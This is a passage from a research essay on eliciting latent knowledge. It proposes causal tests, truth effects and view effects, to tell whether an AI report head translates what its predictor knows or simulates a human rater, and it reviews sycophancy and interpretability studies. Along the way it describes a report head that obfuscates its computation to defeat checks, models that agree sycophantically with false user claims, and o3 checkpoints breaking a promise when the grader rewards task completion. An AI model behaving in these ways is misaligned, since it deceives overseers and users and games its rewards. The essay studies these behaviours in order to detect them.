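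A dishonest head could learn to remove the correlations that testers look for. It would need information about the direction of the human model's errors, and running the full predictor many times to get it would take a lot of computation. A model somewhat better than the human one, but far smaller than the predictor, might provide this information with much less computation. Christiano and colleagues describe their argument as far from watertight and think that some check of this kind may favor the translator. Unlike the counterexample about the rigged camera, this one requires a head that has learned to defeat a particular test, which is much less likely in a model whose training did not include that test.

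### Whether the head contains a model of the human

If a human simulator works by reproducing a person's reasoning, a researcher might look for that reasoning inside the head. One contest proposal called for "mind-blindness", meaning that the head should contain nothing that helps to predict what people believe. Developers would train a separate model to predict human beliefs, then train a detector to reconstruct that model's activations from the head's. They would penalize the head whenever the detector succeeded.

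Such a test has to separate predicting what people would say from answering well, because on easy questions both produce the same answers. The Alignment Research Center suggests either using questions that people are unsure about, which would not appear in the training labels, or predicting something else about people, such as how confident they would be.

A simulator could pass a test of its structure by being hard to read. Any report head has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to other tasks. Cryptographers think it plausible that indistinguishability obfuscation could scramble a program so thoroughly that others could use it only by running it. Much simpler scrambling would defeat the tests that contestants proposed. If the simulator starts out much smaller and faster than the translator, it may still be smaller and faster after scrambling. Scrambling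 would also let a head that memorizes its predictor pass a test of whether a small change would make it work with other predictors.

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for scrambling its computation, so this objection is weaker for a model that never faced such a penalty. But the test would then tend to find a model of the human whether or not the report head used it. Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor already needs a good model of human behavior, because people are part of the world it predicts. This is especially true of language models, which learn from human writing. The report head usually shares computation with the predictor, and a direct translator also has to understand what people mean by their questions. Finding a model of human beliefs in the shared activations therefore shows that the network has what a simulator would need, but this would also be true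 if the report head were a direct translator.

Since every feature has a counterexample, Christiano and colleagues would train many heads with different penalties and data, rather than rely on one, if they had to use a powerful system today. They would treat a plan as dangerous if any head reported tampering. If heads that agreed in training disagreed about a new case, the researchers would trust the alarming answer that a person would not have given. The method fails if no head translates the relevant knowledge. It also fails if developers reward heads for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another, because an alarm would no longer indicate that the head had read something the owner could not see.

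## The fact that would settle which reporter was learned

A direct translator's answer depends on what the predictor knows about the diamond, while a human simulator's depends on what the rater can see. The size of a report head, its speed and its training labels are only indirect evidence of which reporter was learned. The most direct evidence would come from changing the truth variable Z while holding the rater's view V fixed, then changing V while holding Z fixed, and seeing how the answer changes each time.

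Let R be the answer. The direct translator computes R = t(Z), and the human simulator computes R = h(V). (The functions t and h are the f and g of the training loss, renamed after the translator and the human.)

### Both heads respond to the truth signal

In ordinary use, Z causes V, because the predictor works out where the diamond is and uses this to forecast the footage the rater will see. Suppose a researcher runs the model on a night when nothing happens in the vault, but overwrites Z with its value from a night when a thief took the diamond on camera. The predictor now forecasts an empty pedestal, and both heads change their answer from "present" to "gone". The translator does so because Z has changed, and the simulator because the new Z has altered the footage and so the rater's view.

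The experiment shows that the head uses the truth signal, but not by which route. Yang and Jia's experiment on retractions leaves the same question open. When they pushed a model's activations toward "incorrect", the model took back more of its answers, but they had no reason to hold a rater's view fixed.

Listing each head's inputs would not settle which reporter was learned either, because both can have the same input. In the pseudocode Christiano and colleagues wrote for their Game of Life example, both heads take the predictor's probability distribution over everything the cells might have done. The translator checks whether the pattern that makes up the object is in the right place in each possible history of the cells, then adds up the probabilities of the histories where it is. The simulator extracts from each history only what a person would observe, works out what the person would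 conclude, and averages those conclusions, weighted by the predictor's probabilities. The predictor's knowledge therefore affects every answer the simulator gives, but only through what the person would observe.

### Truth effect and view effect

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes the *total effect* of a cause, which includes every route to the outcome, from its *direct effect*, which remains when the experimenter holds everything in between fixed. For example, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which encourages thrombosis. The pill's total effect could therefore look harmless even if the pill itself causes thrombosis. With a human simulator, the total effect is misleading in the opposite way, because Z has a large total effect on the answer but no direct effect.

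To define the two effects, code the answer "present" as R = 1 and "gone" as R = 0. The notation do(Z = gone) means that the researcher sets Z to "gone" from outside, rather than waiting for a case in which it takes that value. The *truth effect*, with the rater's view held at v, is:

TE(v) = E[R | do(Z = present, V = v)] − E[R | do(Z = gone, V = v)]

The *view effect*, with the truth variable held at z, is:

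VE(z) = E[R | do(V = diamond, Z = z)] − E[R | do(V = empty pedestal, Z = z)]

E stands for the average over the cases tested. The truth effect is an example of what Pearl calls a *controlled direct effect*. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines the controlled direct effect of a cause X on an outcome Y as the average of Y when the researcher sets X to 1, minus the average of Y when the researcher sets X to 0, with an intermediate variable M held at the same value both times.

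Here Z replaces X, V replaces M, and R replaces Y. The view effect is also a controlled direct effect, because Pearl's definition requires the researcher to hold every other direct cause of the outcome fixed, whether or not it lies on the path from the cause to the outcome. If Z varied, even a translator's answers would usually match the footage, because the diamond's position affects both. The researcher must also hold fixed anything else that could influence the answer, such as a memo in the prompt or an opinion the user has expressed.

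A direct effect can depend on the value at which the experimenter holds the other variable. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug therefore has no effect when the aspirin is held at zero, but it works when the aspirin is held at some other dose. Likewise, a researcher who finds no truth effect at one value of V cannot conclude that there is none at another.

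A researcher can run a network on the same input as often as necessary and change one quantity each time. This avoids a problem that Pearl discusses. Medical researchers have to compare groups because no doctor can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated.

### The four cells of the SmartVault

Suppose the diamond is either present or gone, and the camera shows either a diamond or an empty pedestal. The table gives the answers of four heads. The mixed head, which can arise when developers reward quick answers, answers "present" if the diamond is there or the owner believes it is.

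| Diamond | Camera shows | Translator | Simulator | Always "present" | Mixed head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | diamond | present | present | present | present |
| present | empty pedestal | present | gone | present | present |
| gone | diamond | gone | present | present | present |
| gone | empty pedestal | gone | gone | present | gone |

The argument from separation starts with a model that knows the diamond is gone but answers "present" while the camera shows a diamond. This observation fills only one cell of the head's record, in the third row. It rules out a faultless translator but not the other three heads, which all give the same false answer there.

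An ordinary theft in view of the camera exposes the head that always answers "present". To tell the simulator from the mixed head, the researcher needs a case where the diamond is present but the camera shows an empty pedestal. An operator could stage this by playing the camera an old recording of the empty room. Only the simulator would raise a false alarm. A developer worried about robberies might never run this test, since the owner loses nothing when the diamond is still there.

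If the head is trained on cases that raters judge correctly, its answers in the first and fourth rows are fixed. If its answer depends only on whether the diamond is there and whether the owner believes it is, there are four ways to fill in the other two rows. Three are the translator, the simulator and the mixed head, and the fourth is a cautious head that answers "present" only if both are true. If all four are equally likely to begin with, a false "present" in the third row leaves the simulator and the mixed head at 50% each. A false "gone" in the second row would then leave only the simulator.

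The truth and view effects follow from the table by subtraction:

| Report head | Truth effect, camera shows diamond | Truth effect, camera shows empty pedestal | View effect, diamond present | View effect, diamond gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "present" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed head | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher studying hidden robberies would probably measure the truth effect while the camera shows a diamond, and the view effect while the diamond is gone. Under these conditions, the simulator and the mixed head both have a truth effect of 0 and a view effect of 1. The truth affects the mixed head's report only when the camera shows an empty pedestal.

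### Two findings that would identify a simulator

To conclude that a report head is a human simulator, a researcher needs to establish two facts:

1. Changing Z has no effect on the answer in cases where the evidence misleads the rater. The head is then not translating the predictor's knowledge in those cases.
2. The answer follows the rater's belief as the evidence changes, including the particular mistakes that the rater makes.

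The head that always answers "present" satisfies the first condition but not the second. To test the second, the researcher can show real raters various pieces of evidence and record what they conclude. This gives an estimate of h(v) for each view v, which the researcher can compare with the head's answers at each value of Z.

Degrees of confidence make this comparison more informative. In Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode, the simulator outputs a probability. Suppose raters are 95% sure that the diamond is safe after watching smooth footage, 70% sure after a brief flicker, and 20% sure after seeing a passing truck's shadow that looks like a thief. A simulator should reproduce all three figures, including the unjustifiably low one for the shadow. A head that had merely learned to give reassuring reports should not become less confident when the shadow appears.

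Averages can hide the difference between a simulator and the random-seed head, which picks one possible world that fits the footage. The head matches the raters' confidence on average, and its average truth effect is zero. But with the footage held fixed, its answer can switch between "safe" and "gone" when the predictor's state changes, while a simulator's answer stays the same. Pearl defines the controlled direct effect for a single case as well as an average, and a researcher should check both.

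Some of these comparisons need no intervention on the network. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for two situations with nearly identical actions and observations, where tampering is obvious in one but not in the other. Tampering occurs in both, so a head that reports only the obvious case shows a view effect. To test for a truth effect, the tester can compare two vaults with identical footage when a thief has robbed only one of them. In both comparisons, the tester has to know what really happened.

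A pleasing head can also meet both conditions, unless the tests include cases in which the rater wants one answer and believes another.

### Who makes the claim and who grades the answer

A context follower, which gives weight to whatever the prompt asserts, could show no truth effect when a memo falsely states that the diamond is safe. The memo is also part of the rater's evidence, so a researcher has to vary it separately from the rest of that evidence.

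In every case in the table below, a thief has taken the diamond. The rater has either watched rigged footage or seen the theft through a second camera. If he saw the theft, the memo does not persuade him. I assume that when there is no memo, the context follower reports what the predictor knows.

| Memo states that the diamond is safe | Rater's other evidence | Simulator | Context follower |
|---|---|---|---|
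| yes | rigged footage | present | present |
| yes | saw the theft | gone | present |
| no | rigged footage | present | gone |
| no | saw the theft | gone | gone |

The heads differ in the two middle rows, in opposite directions. Varying the author of the memo is another test. A simulator should weight a claim only as much as the rater would trust its source, so a memo from a guard who spent the night in the vault should affect its report more than one from a guard who was at home. A sycophantic head would give special weight to the user's own claims, even if the rater knew that the user was misinformed.

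A researcher can also change the grader while keeping the claim the same. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad did this, a user's false belief had a similar influence whether or not the grader changed. That result is evidence against a head that infers what each reader believes, but the head could still simulate the kind of rater used in its training, regardless of the grader described in the prompt. To test for this, developers could train a second head with raters who have better evidence, then compare the two heads on cases where the original raters would be wrong. This takes more resources than editing a prompt, and better evidence would also change which answers please the raters.

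### Telling a simulator from a faulty translator

A faulty translator still reads Z, so its mistakes depend on where the diamond is, not on what the camera shows. Suppose a researcher tests 20 locations for the diamond, half inside the vault and half outside, under each of five camera conditions, for a total of 100 cases. In four conditions the footage gives raters the right answer, and in the fifth a rigged camera always shows the diamond on its pedestal.

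A translator that wrongly treats one corner of the vault as outside makes five mistakes about that corner, one under each camera condition. The simulator makes ten mistakes with the rigged camera, one for each location outside the vault. The number of mistakes alone would reveal little, but in a table with locations as rows and camera conditions as columns, the faulty translator's mistakes would all be in one row and the simulator's in one column.

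This method works only if the rater's mistakes come from the evidence. Bob, in Mallen and colleagues' hemisphere task, has the facts but applies the wrong rule, so no change in the evidence would distinguish a head that simulates him from a faulty translator. The head might still contain a representation of Bob, but the dependence of R on Z and V would not show whether it does.

### Finding the two variables

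To apply the definitions, a researcher must know which activations carry Z and which carry V. Christiano and colleagues raise the possibility that a neuron that seems to represent the diamond actually represents whether a human thinks there is a diamond. A researcher who confused the two would get the verdict backwards. Changing the supposed truth variable would change a simulator's answer even with the footage held fixed, so the researcher would conclude that the simulator responds to the truth. The same change would not affect a translator's answer, so the researcher would conclude that the translator ignores the truth.

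The predictor's output provides a check that does not involve the report head. In an ordinary case, the footage it forecasts should change if the diamond's position is changed, but not if only the owner's beliefs are changed, at least until the owner acts on them in front of a camera.

The check fits an account of representation that *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes from the philosophical literature. On this account, an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first requirement. The diamond variable meets all three. It carries information about the diamond, the predictor uses it to forecast the footage, and if a thief deceives the predictor, it will have the value "present" when the diamond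 is gone.

Even a correctly identified variable may have copies elsewhere in the network. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found strong signs of such redundancy in a Gemma 2 model. They gave it 948 situations involving social pressure and used system prompts to induce three styles of sycophancy, which they call affiliative, ingratiating and conflict-avoidant. For each style, they identified a few directions that captured how the model's activations differed from those in a neutral run.

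Adding these directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioral shift for the ingratiating style, 86% for the affiliative style and 40% for the conflict-avoidant style. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run caused less than 7% disruption for every style, on a scale where removing random directions scores 0% and erasing the whole layer scores 100%. Jain and colleagues conclude that the directions are sufficient to produce the behavior but not necessary, because the model has other ways to carry the same information.

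The same redundancy could hide a truth effect. If a translator reads the diamond's location from three places and a researcher changes only one, its answer may stay the same, making it look like a simulator. Before relying on a null result, the researcher should therefore show that the same intervention can change another output known to depend on Z, such as the forecast footage. A simulator can also look like a translator if the researcher doesn't hold every copy of V fixed, because a change in Z may still affect its answer through the copy left free.

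### Internal states that never occur naturally

To measure the truth effect, a researcher may have to combine values of Z and V that seldom occur together. When a thief really rigs the camera, the predictor's other variables represent the rigging, which explains why the diamond is gone while the footage looks normal. If the researcher sets only Z and V, the camera variable may still represent a working camera. The head then receives inconsistent information about the vault, and its answer may not resemble the one it would give in a real robbery.

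Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that a common kind of patching will eventually produce unnatural states. Suppose that all the natural states of a two-neuron network lie within a circle of radius r centered at the origin, and that (r, 0) and (0, r) are two of them. Taking the first neuron's value from (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because its distance from the center is r√2, or about 1.41r. The same happens with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes.

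Grant and colleagues also found that three methods researchers use on real models produce departures from the natural distribution. Some departures are harmless, because changes in that direction don't affect the later layers. Others activate a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that has no influence in normal operation but can produce the expected output when the network is in an unusual state.

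To measure how well researchers could detect this problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but certain interventions could activate them. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions on two grammatical tasks, choosing between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she". For each intervention, they switched off the planted pathway to see whether the intervention's success had depended on it.

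A patched state's distance from natural states did not work as a warning sign on the pronoun task. Two standard measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at picking out the successes that depended on a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance. Those successes were, if anything, closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen had more success with later layers. Their test keeps each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also accounts for combinations of neurons did better in most of these cases, though not reliably.

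Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially prone to this problem. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction in the activations that changes the output in the way a hypothesis predicts. When the models contained planted pathways of the more visible kinds during the search, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. A search for a "truth direction" that changes the report could similarly find a route that the report head never uses, and make a simulator look like a translator.

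It is less clear how often this happens in unaltered models. In the unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the verb task did, but Liu and Chen had kept that search from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. The range test would also miss pathways in which only the combination of neurons is unusual.

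An intervention isolates Z but may create an unnatural state. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking values from real cases, such as robberies with a rigged camera. They can also compare the result with natural pairs of vaults that have identical footage. These pairs avoid unnatural states but may differ in more than Z. If both methods show a truth effect of similar size, neither weakness is likely to explain it.

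### One network, several causal descriptions

Interventions can also support more than one account of how a network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested two different algorithms for XOR and found that each matched this network in several places, where the network responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted.

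Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. If the map can be as complicated as they like, then under fairly weak assumptions they can match any algorithm to any network that gives the same outputs. Sutter and colleagues even obtained perfect scores on language models with random weights, because the map itself supplied the structure they were looking for. These untrained models could not do the task, which was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something.

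Researchers can prevent this extreme result by restricting themselves to linear maps, which can only rotate, stretch and combine activations. More than one explanation may still fit, since Méloux and colleagues found their rival explanations without complicated maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that if you change the coordinates of a causal model's variables and adjust its functions to match, you get a different model that is equally faithful to the network.

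These results don't defeat the proposal, because the translator and simulator heads give different answers when the evidence misleads the rater, and no change of coordinates can turn the answer "gone" into "present". The XOR algorithms, by contrast, have identical outputs for every input. The ambiguity is more serious when a researcher wants to extend a finding to cases whose answers nobody can check, because doing so depends on having identified the right internal variables.

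*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that the causal match is easy to obtain in principle but argues that a good explanation must also predict what the system will do in new circumstances. It cites work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that had learned to judge whether a price lies between two numbers might then be given the price in Turkish lira.

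A similar standard would make the truth effect harder to manufacture. The researcher would locate Z and V using one set of robberies, fix the maps, and then predict the head's answers for methods of tampering not in that set. A map complicated enough to fit any hypothesis would be unlikely to predict these new answers. Success would still be evidence only about the kinds of tampering tested, and the case for extending it to other kinds would depend on how much the tested kinds differed from one another.

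### Concepts the model does not share

The notation do(Z = gone) also assumes that the predictor has a single state for the diamond being gone. A predictor that represents the vault atom by atom has an enormous number of such states. The thief may have carried the diamond out of the building in a bag or crushed it to dust. A researcher has to choose one state, and the head may respond to some but not others. Averaging over states from realistic thefts gives a usable definition, but the result depends on which thefts the researcher considers realistic.

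Some human concepts may have no good counterpart in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows the flu comes from viruses, questioned by people who attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, they would like the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real caused the pattern these people call miasma. If someone poisoned the guests one by one, they would like it to answer that no miasma was present. A researcher who wanted to switch miasma on and off inside the predictor would have to decide which changes to the viruses count as changes to miasma. Christiano and colleagues would not treat a wrong answer about miasma as a clear failure, because the human concept is too vague.

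Diamonds and rooms are less vague, but the map from the predictor's variables to those concepts may still be very complicated. Christiano and colleagues' worst case is a map more complex than the predictor itself. A report head could then easily create the structure that researchers hope to find, much as Sutter and colleagues used maps to find an algorithm in random weights. For such concepts, a measured truth effect may reflect the map more than the head. Friedl and colleagues' theorems do not help here, because they assume shared variables.

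### Heads that differ by topic

A head can work differently on different topics, and a single figure for the truth effect can hide this. Suppose a head translates on questions about objects and simulates the rater on questions about cameras. If the test questions are split evenly between the two topics, its average truth effect in cases that mislead the rater is 0.5. A head that always gives a probability halfway between the predictor's and the rater's would have the same average. The first head would be entirely reliable about diamonds but useless for detecting a rigged camera, while the second would be partly informative about both.

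Researchers should therefore report the effects separately for each topic and each kind of deception. They can also check whether the truth affects the head's answers through the same activations in several topics. If intervening on one group of activations stops the head from using the truth about diamonds, cameras and doors, the head probably has a common mechanism for translating the predictor's knowledge. If each topic depends on different activations, a truth effect for diamonds gives little reason to expect one for an attack that corrupts the camera's memory.

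## What interventions on current language models show

Researchers do not yet seem to have measured both the truth effect and the view effect of the same report head in a current language model. The closest experiments study sycophancy. They take a question that a model can answer, add a false opinion from the user, and intervene on the model's activations to see what changes the answer. The question stays the same while the opinion varies, so they measure something like a view effect for a single piece of evidence.

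### Swapping activations between two prompts

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions. In one version of each prompt, the user also said something like "I believe the right answer is B", where B was picked at random from the three wrong options. The models chose the user's wrong option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

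The researchers then patched activations in two of the models at the layer where the prompts with and without an opinion differed most, which was layer 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Putting activations from the prompt without an opinion into the run with one reduced sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap raised sycophancy to 47% on prompts that contained no opinion.

In each run, the text stayed the same and the model's internal state at a late layer varied. But Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, so by that point the state already contains most of the model's decision. Copying the state from one run to another moves the answer together with whatever produced it, so the swap can't show whether the answer came from the user's opinion, an estimate of a rater's belief, or something else.

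Two other comparisons are more informative about the report head. Describing the user as a beginner or an expert changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4% in any model, while stating the opinion as "I believe" instead of "they believe" raised it by 13.6% on average. A rater deciding whether to trust an opinion should care more about expertise than grammar, so this pattern fits poorly with a report head that works out what a sensible rater would conclude. However, the activations for the different levels of expertise were almost the same, so these models may not have registered the user's expertise, in which case a simulator couldn't have used it.

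### An opinion that arrives before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated the influence of an opinion from the process of picking an answer. They used science questions that a model answered correctly without an opinion in the prompt and wrongly with one. They also wrote a third version of each prompt, with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped. If helium is the right answer and its letter changes from D to B, a model that knows the answer is helium should change its answer from D to B. The model's letter therefore changes in both altered versions, but an opinion causes the change in only one.

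Chen and colleagues copied the state at the last token of the plain prompt into the other two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far this restored the original letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it into the run with swapped letters had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. Copying it into the run with the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model retrieved its answer.

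A few *attention heads*, small components that move information between tokens, carry the opinion to that token. They are unrelated to report heads. Replacing the output of four such heads with their output from the plain run cut sycophancy from 100% to 13.5%. Turning a head off is cruder, because the head may have other functions. Even so, turning off a single head raised accuracy in the runs with an opinion by up to 44 percentage points, and lowered it in the plain runs by at most 6. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread across more heads, and replacing the output of ten of them left sycophancy at 18.6% and 23.0%.

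In these patching experiments, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and varied the internal signal for the user's opinion. The signal does not depend on particular words, since largely the same heads were responsible when the user described hydrogen as the lightest element instead of naming it. The signal also seems to indicate which option the user prefers without containing the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied it into an unrelated question, the probability of the original wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as when they copied the output of the later heads, which retrieve the answer.

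### Whether the truth came first

The timing in Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that sycophancy, at least toward opinions that name an answer, occurs because the opinion comes first and biases the model's retrieval. The model may therefore never retrieve the correct answer in that run, rather than retrieving it and then overriding it.

Both studies also used the *logit lens*, which converts a model's state at an intermediate layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama, neither the correct nor the wrong option clearly led in the early layers. Despite their paper's title, Wang and colleagues report that the model never strongly preferred the correct answer when the user had stated a wrong one.

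The first premise of the argument from separation requires an accurate signal to be present when the model gives the false answer. A correct answer to the plain prompt shows only that the model can retrieve the fact under other conditions. Similarly, Yang and Jia's models named the wrong politician but could answer separate questions about that person's birthplace.

The logit lens would miss a truth signal that the model has not yet converted into the form of an answer, or that it holds at another token. In Chen and colleagues' account, the model normally retrieves the answer by moving information from the correct option's token to the end of the prompt. That information could still be present at the correct option's token when the opinion causes the model to retrieve from another option.

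Overriding better describes what happens when a user merely asks "Are you sure?" after the model has already answered correctly. In Llama, only four of the ten early heads with the strongest effects were the same as for a stated opinion. Several of the heads specific to this kind of pressure strongly encoded the original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it.

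Post-training strengthened the influence of a stated answer in Llama, but that influence was already present in the base model, which has no rater to simulate. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same before and after post-training, while their average effect more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the original answer. The effect of the heads that retrieve answers hardly changed.

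### Other sources and other audiences

If sycophancy were only a way to win the user's approval, the same false claim should influence a model much less when it comes from someone else. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this on four frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra from OpenAI. They kept the question and the wrong option fixed and varied the source that endorsed that option: the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

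The models followed false claims from every kind of source, but they followed credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They became more likely to adopt an answer as the stated accuracy of its source rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. But an unsupported claim from the user moved the models more than one from a friend or another ordinary person.

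The comparison kept the claim fixed and varied whether the audience was the user or a private grader. The user's false belief had about the same influence in both cases. Misunderstood instructions don't explain this result, because the models answered questions about the instructions correctly and could use them in a separate decision where points depended on whether the user would see the response.

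These results favor the view that the model is a context follower. A context follower doesn't need to represent what its audience wants or believes, so changing the audience should make little difference to its behavior.

An intervention on two smaller models supports this explanation. Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, choosing them only for their contribution to sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, while their performance on unrelated tasks changed little. When the researchers chose weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different random samples. The two behaviors therefore appear to depend on partly the same weights.

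The effect of credibility is weaker evidence against a human simulator than it appears, because a rater would probably also trust a textbook over the user. The result about the audience is more useful, but its meaning depends on which rater the model is supposed to simulate.

### A rater fixed in the weights

The report head could still be a human simulator if it simulates an average rater from its training, whatever audience the prompt describes. Shapira and colleagues' experiment varied who would see the answer but not what the judge believed, and the prompt in both conditions said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the report head doesn't tailor its answers to please the particular user, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't simulate a typical rater.

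Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give another reason to be cautious about descriptions in a prompt in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*: a capable model may recognize a statement about its grader as a test. They instead taught models about the grader by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents. One copy of a model learned that the grader rewards completing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. Both then faced the same task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

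The researchers tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 that had not received safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The prompt was the same in both conditions, so information stored in the weights can strongly influence behavior even when the prompt does not supply it.

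This makes the defender's reply more plausible, but the intervention changed the model's belief about which behavior the grader *rewards*, whereas a human simulator depends on what a rater believes about the question. A head that optimizes for the best rating would also behave as the late checkpoint did. In addition, breaking a promise is an action, whereas a report head answers questions of fact.

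### Training with a described evaluator

If the average rater is fixed in the weights because the model never learned to distinguish between raters, training could teach it to do so. Harris and colleagues propose a method for this called *evaluation-conditioned training*, in which each training prompt describes the evaluator whose standards determine the reward. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any the model encountered in training and hope that it answers by that evaluator's standards.

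In their main experiment on sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. A number s described how suggestible the evaluator was, and the basic reward depended on it as follows:

| User's sum | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | "incorrect" | 1 |
| wrong | "correct" | s |
| right | "correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
| right | "incorrect" | 0 |

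Agreeing with a wrong sum earns more reward than rejecting it when s is above 1, and less when s is below 1. Harris and colleagues drew s from between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. If the values were spread evenly, agreeing with a wrong sum would earn 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model without information about s would get no more reward on average for the honest answer. A model with that information can learn when the honest answer earns more.

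For the final test, the researchers described an evaluator with a suggestibility of 0%, which the models had not encountered in training. Models trained with correct descriptions agreed with wrong sums 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions. Their accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. Random descriptions did not help, so the improvement did not come from extra text in the prompt. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between runs. The method worked in six of the nine runs, and in the other three the model stayed about as sycophantic as before training.

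This test varied the described evaluator and kept the sums fixed. In the models with correct labels, agreement with wrong sums rose steadily as the description became more permissive, but it hardly changed in the other two groups. A report head can therefore learn to answer differently for different evaluators, and it can ignore such descriptions if they had no meaning in its training. This gives some support to the defender's explanation of why audience made no difference in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. The support is limited because Qwen agreed with 47.4% of wrong sums before any of this training, so its tendency to agree did not come from the suggestible rewards.

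The method doesn't establish that the better answers come from a direct translator, because a translator and a simulator of a strict evaluator would both reject a wrong sum. A suggestible evaluator in this experiment also holds no beliefs about arithmetic. The number s only sets the reward for agreeing, and a pleasing head could learn to maximize that reward.

In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles with labels that described the slant. When asked for an "unbiased" perspective, the model gave even-handed responses in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model, before any training on the slanted articles, reached 82.0%. The labels helped the model avoid some of the bias in its training data, but political balance has no single correct answer, so this experiment can't measure a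 truth effect.

### The user's opinion and the rater's belief

A model that agrees with a user's wrong sum is following the user's opinion rather than the rater's belief, since almost any rater would know the sum is wrong. A rater may still prefer the agreeable answer, but that would be a reason to expect a pleasing head.

A rater could look up or work out the answers to most of the questions in these experiments. An error that matches the user's opinion is therefore poor evidence for a human simulator, because the simulated rater would have to share the user's mistake. Some raters may have trusted the user without checking, but an experimenter would have to measure how often that happened.

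A question with three plausible answers could separate the possibilities. Suppose a user asks which desert is the largest in the world and suggests the Gobi. The right answer is the Antarctic desert, but suppose most raters in the training data would have said the Sahara. If the model knows the right answer, a direct translator outputs "Antarctic", a simulator of those raters outputs "Sahara", and a sycophantic head outputs "Gobi". If the user suggested the Antarctic desert instead, the sycophantic head would be right, but the simulator would still output "Sahara".

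The choice of wrong answers affects how well existing experiments could make this comparison. Wang and colleagues picked the user's wrong option at random, so it would often differ from the mistake a rater would make. They also recorded wrong answers that differed from the user's opinion, but did not check whether people commonly make these mistakes. Shapira and colleagues had the user endorse the wrong option that another model considered most plausible. If people found the same option plausible, following the user and simulating a mistaken rater would lead to the same answer.

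### Changing the truth signal while the text stays fixed

Several experiments have changed an internal truth signal without changing the prompt. None of them both used cases where the evidence would mislead a rater and checked that the model's representation of the rater's view stayed the same. So no one has run the half of the deciding test that measures the truth effect in a form that could distinguish a translator from a simulator.

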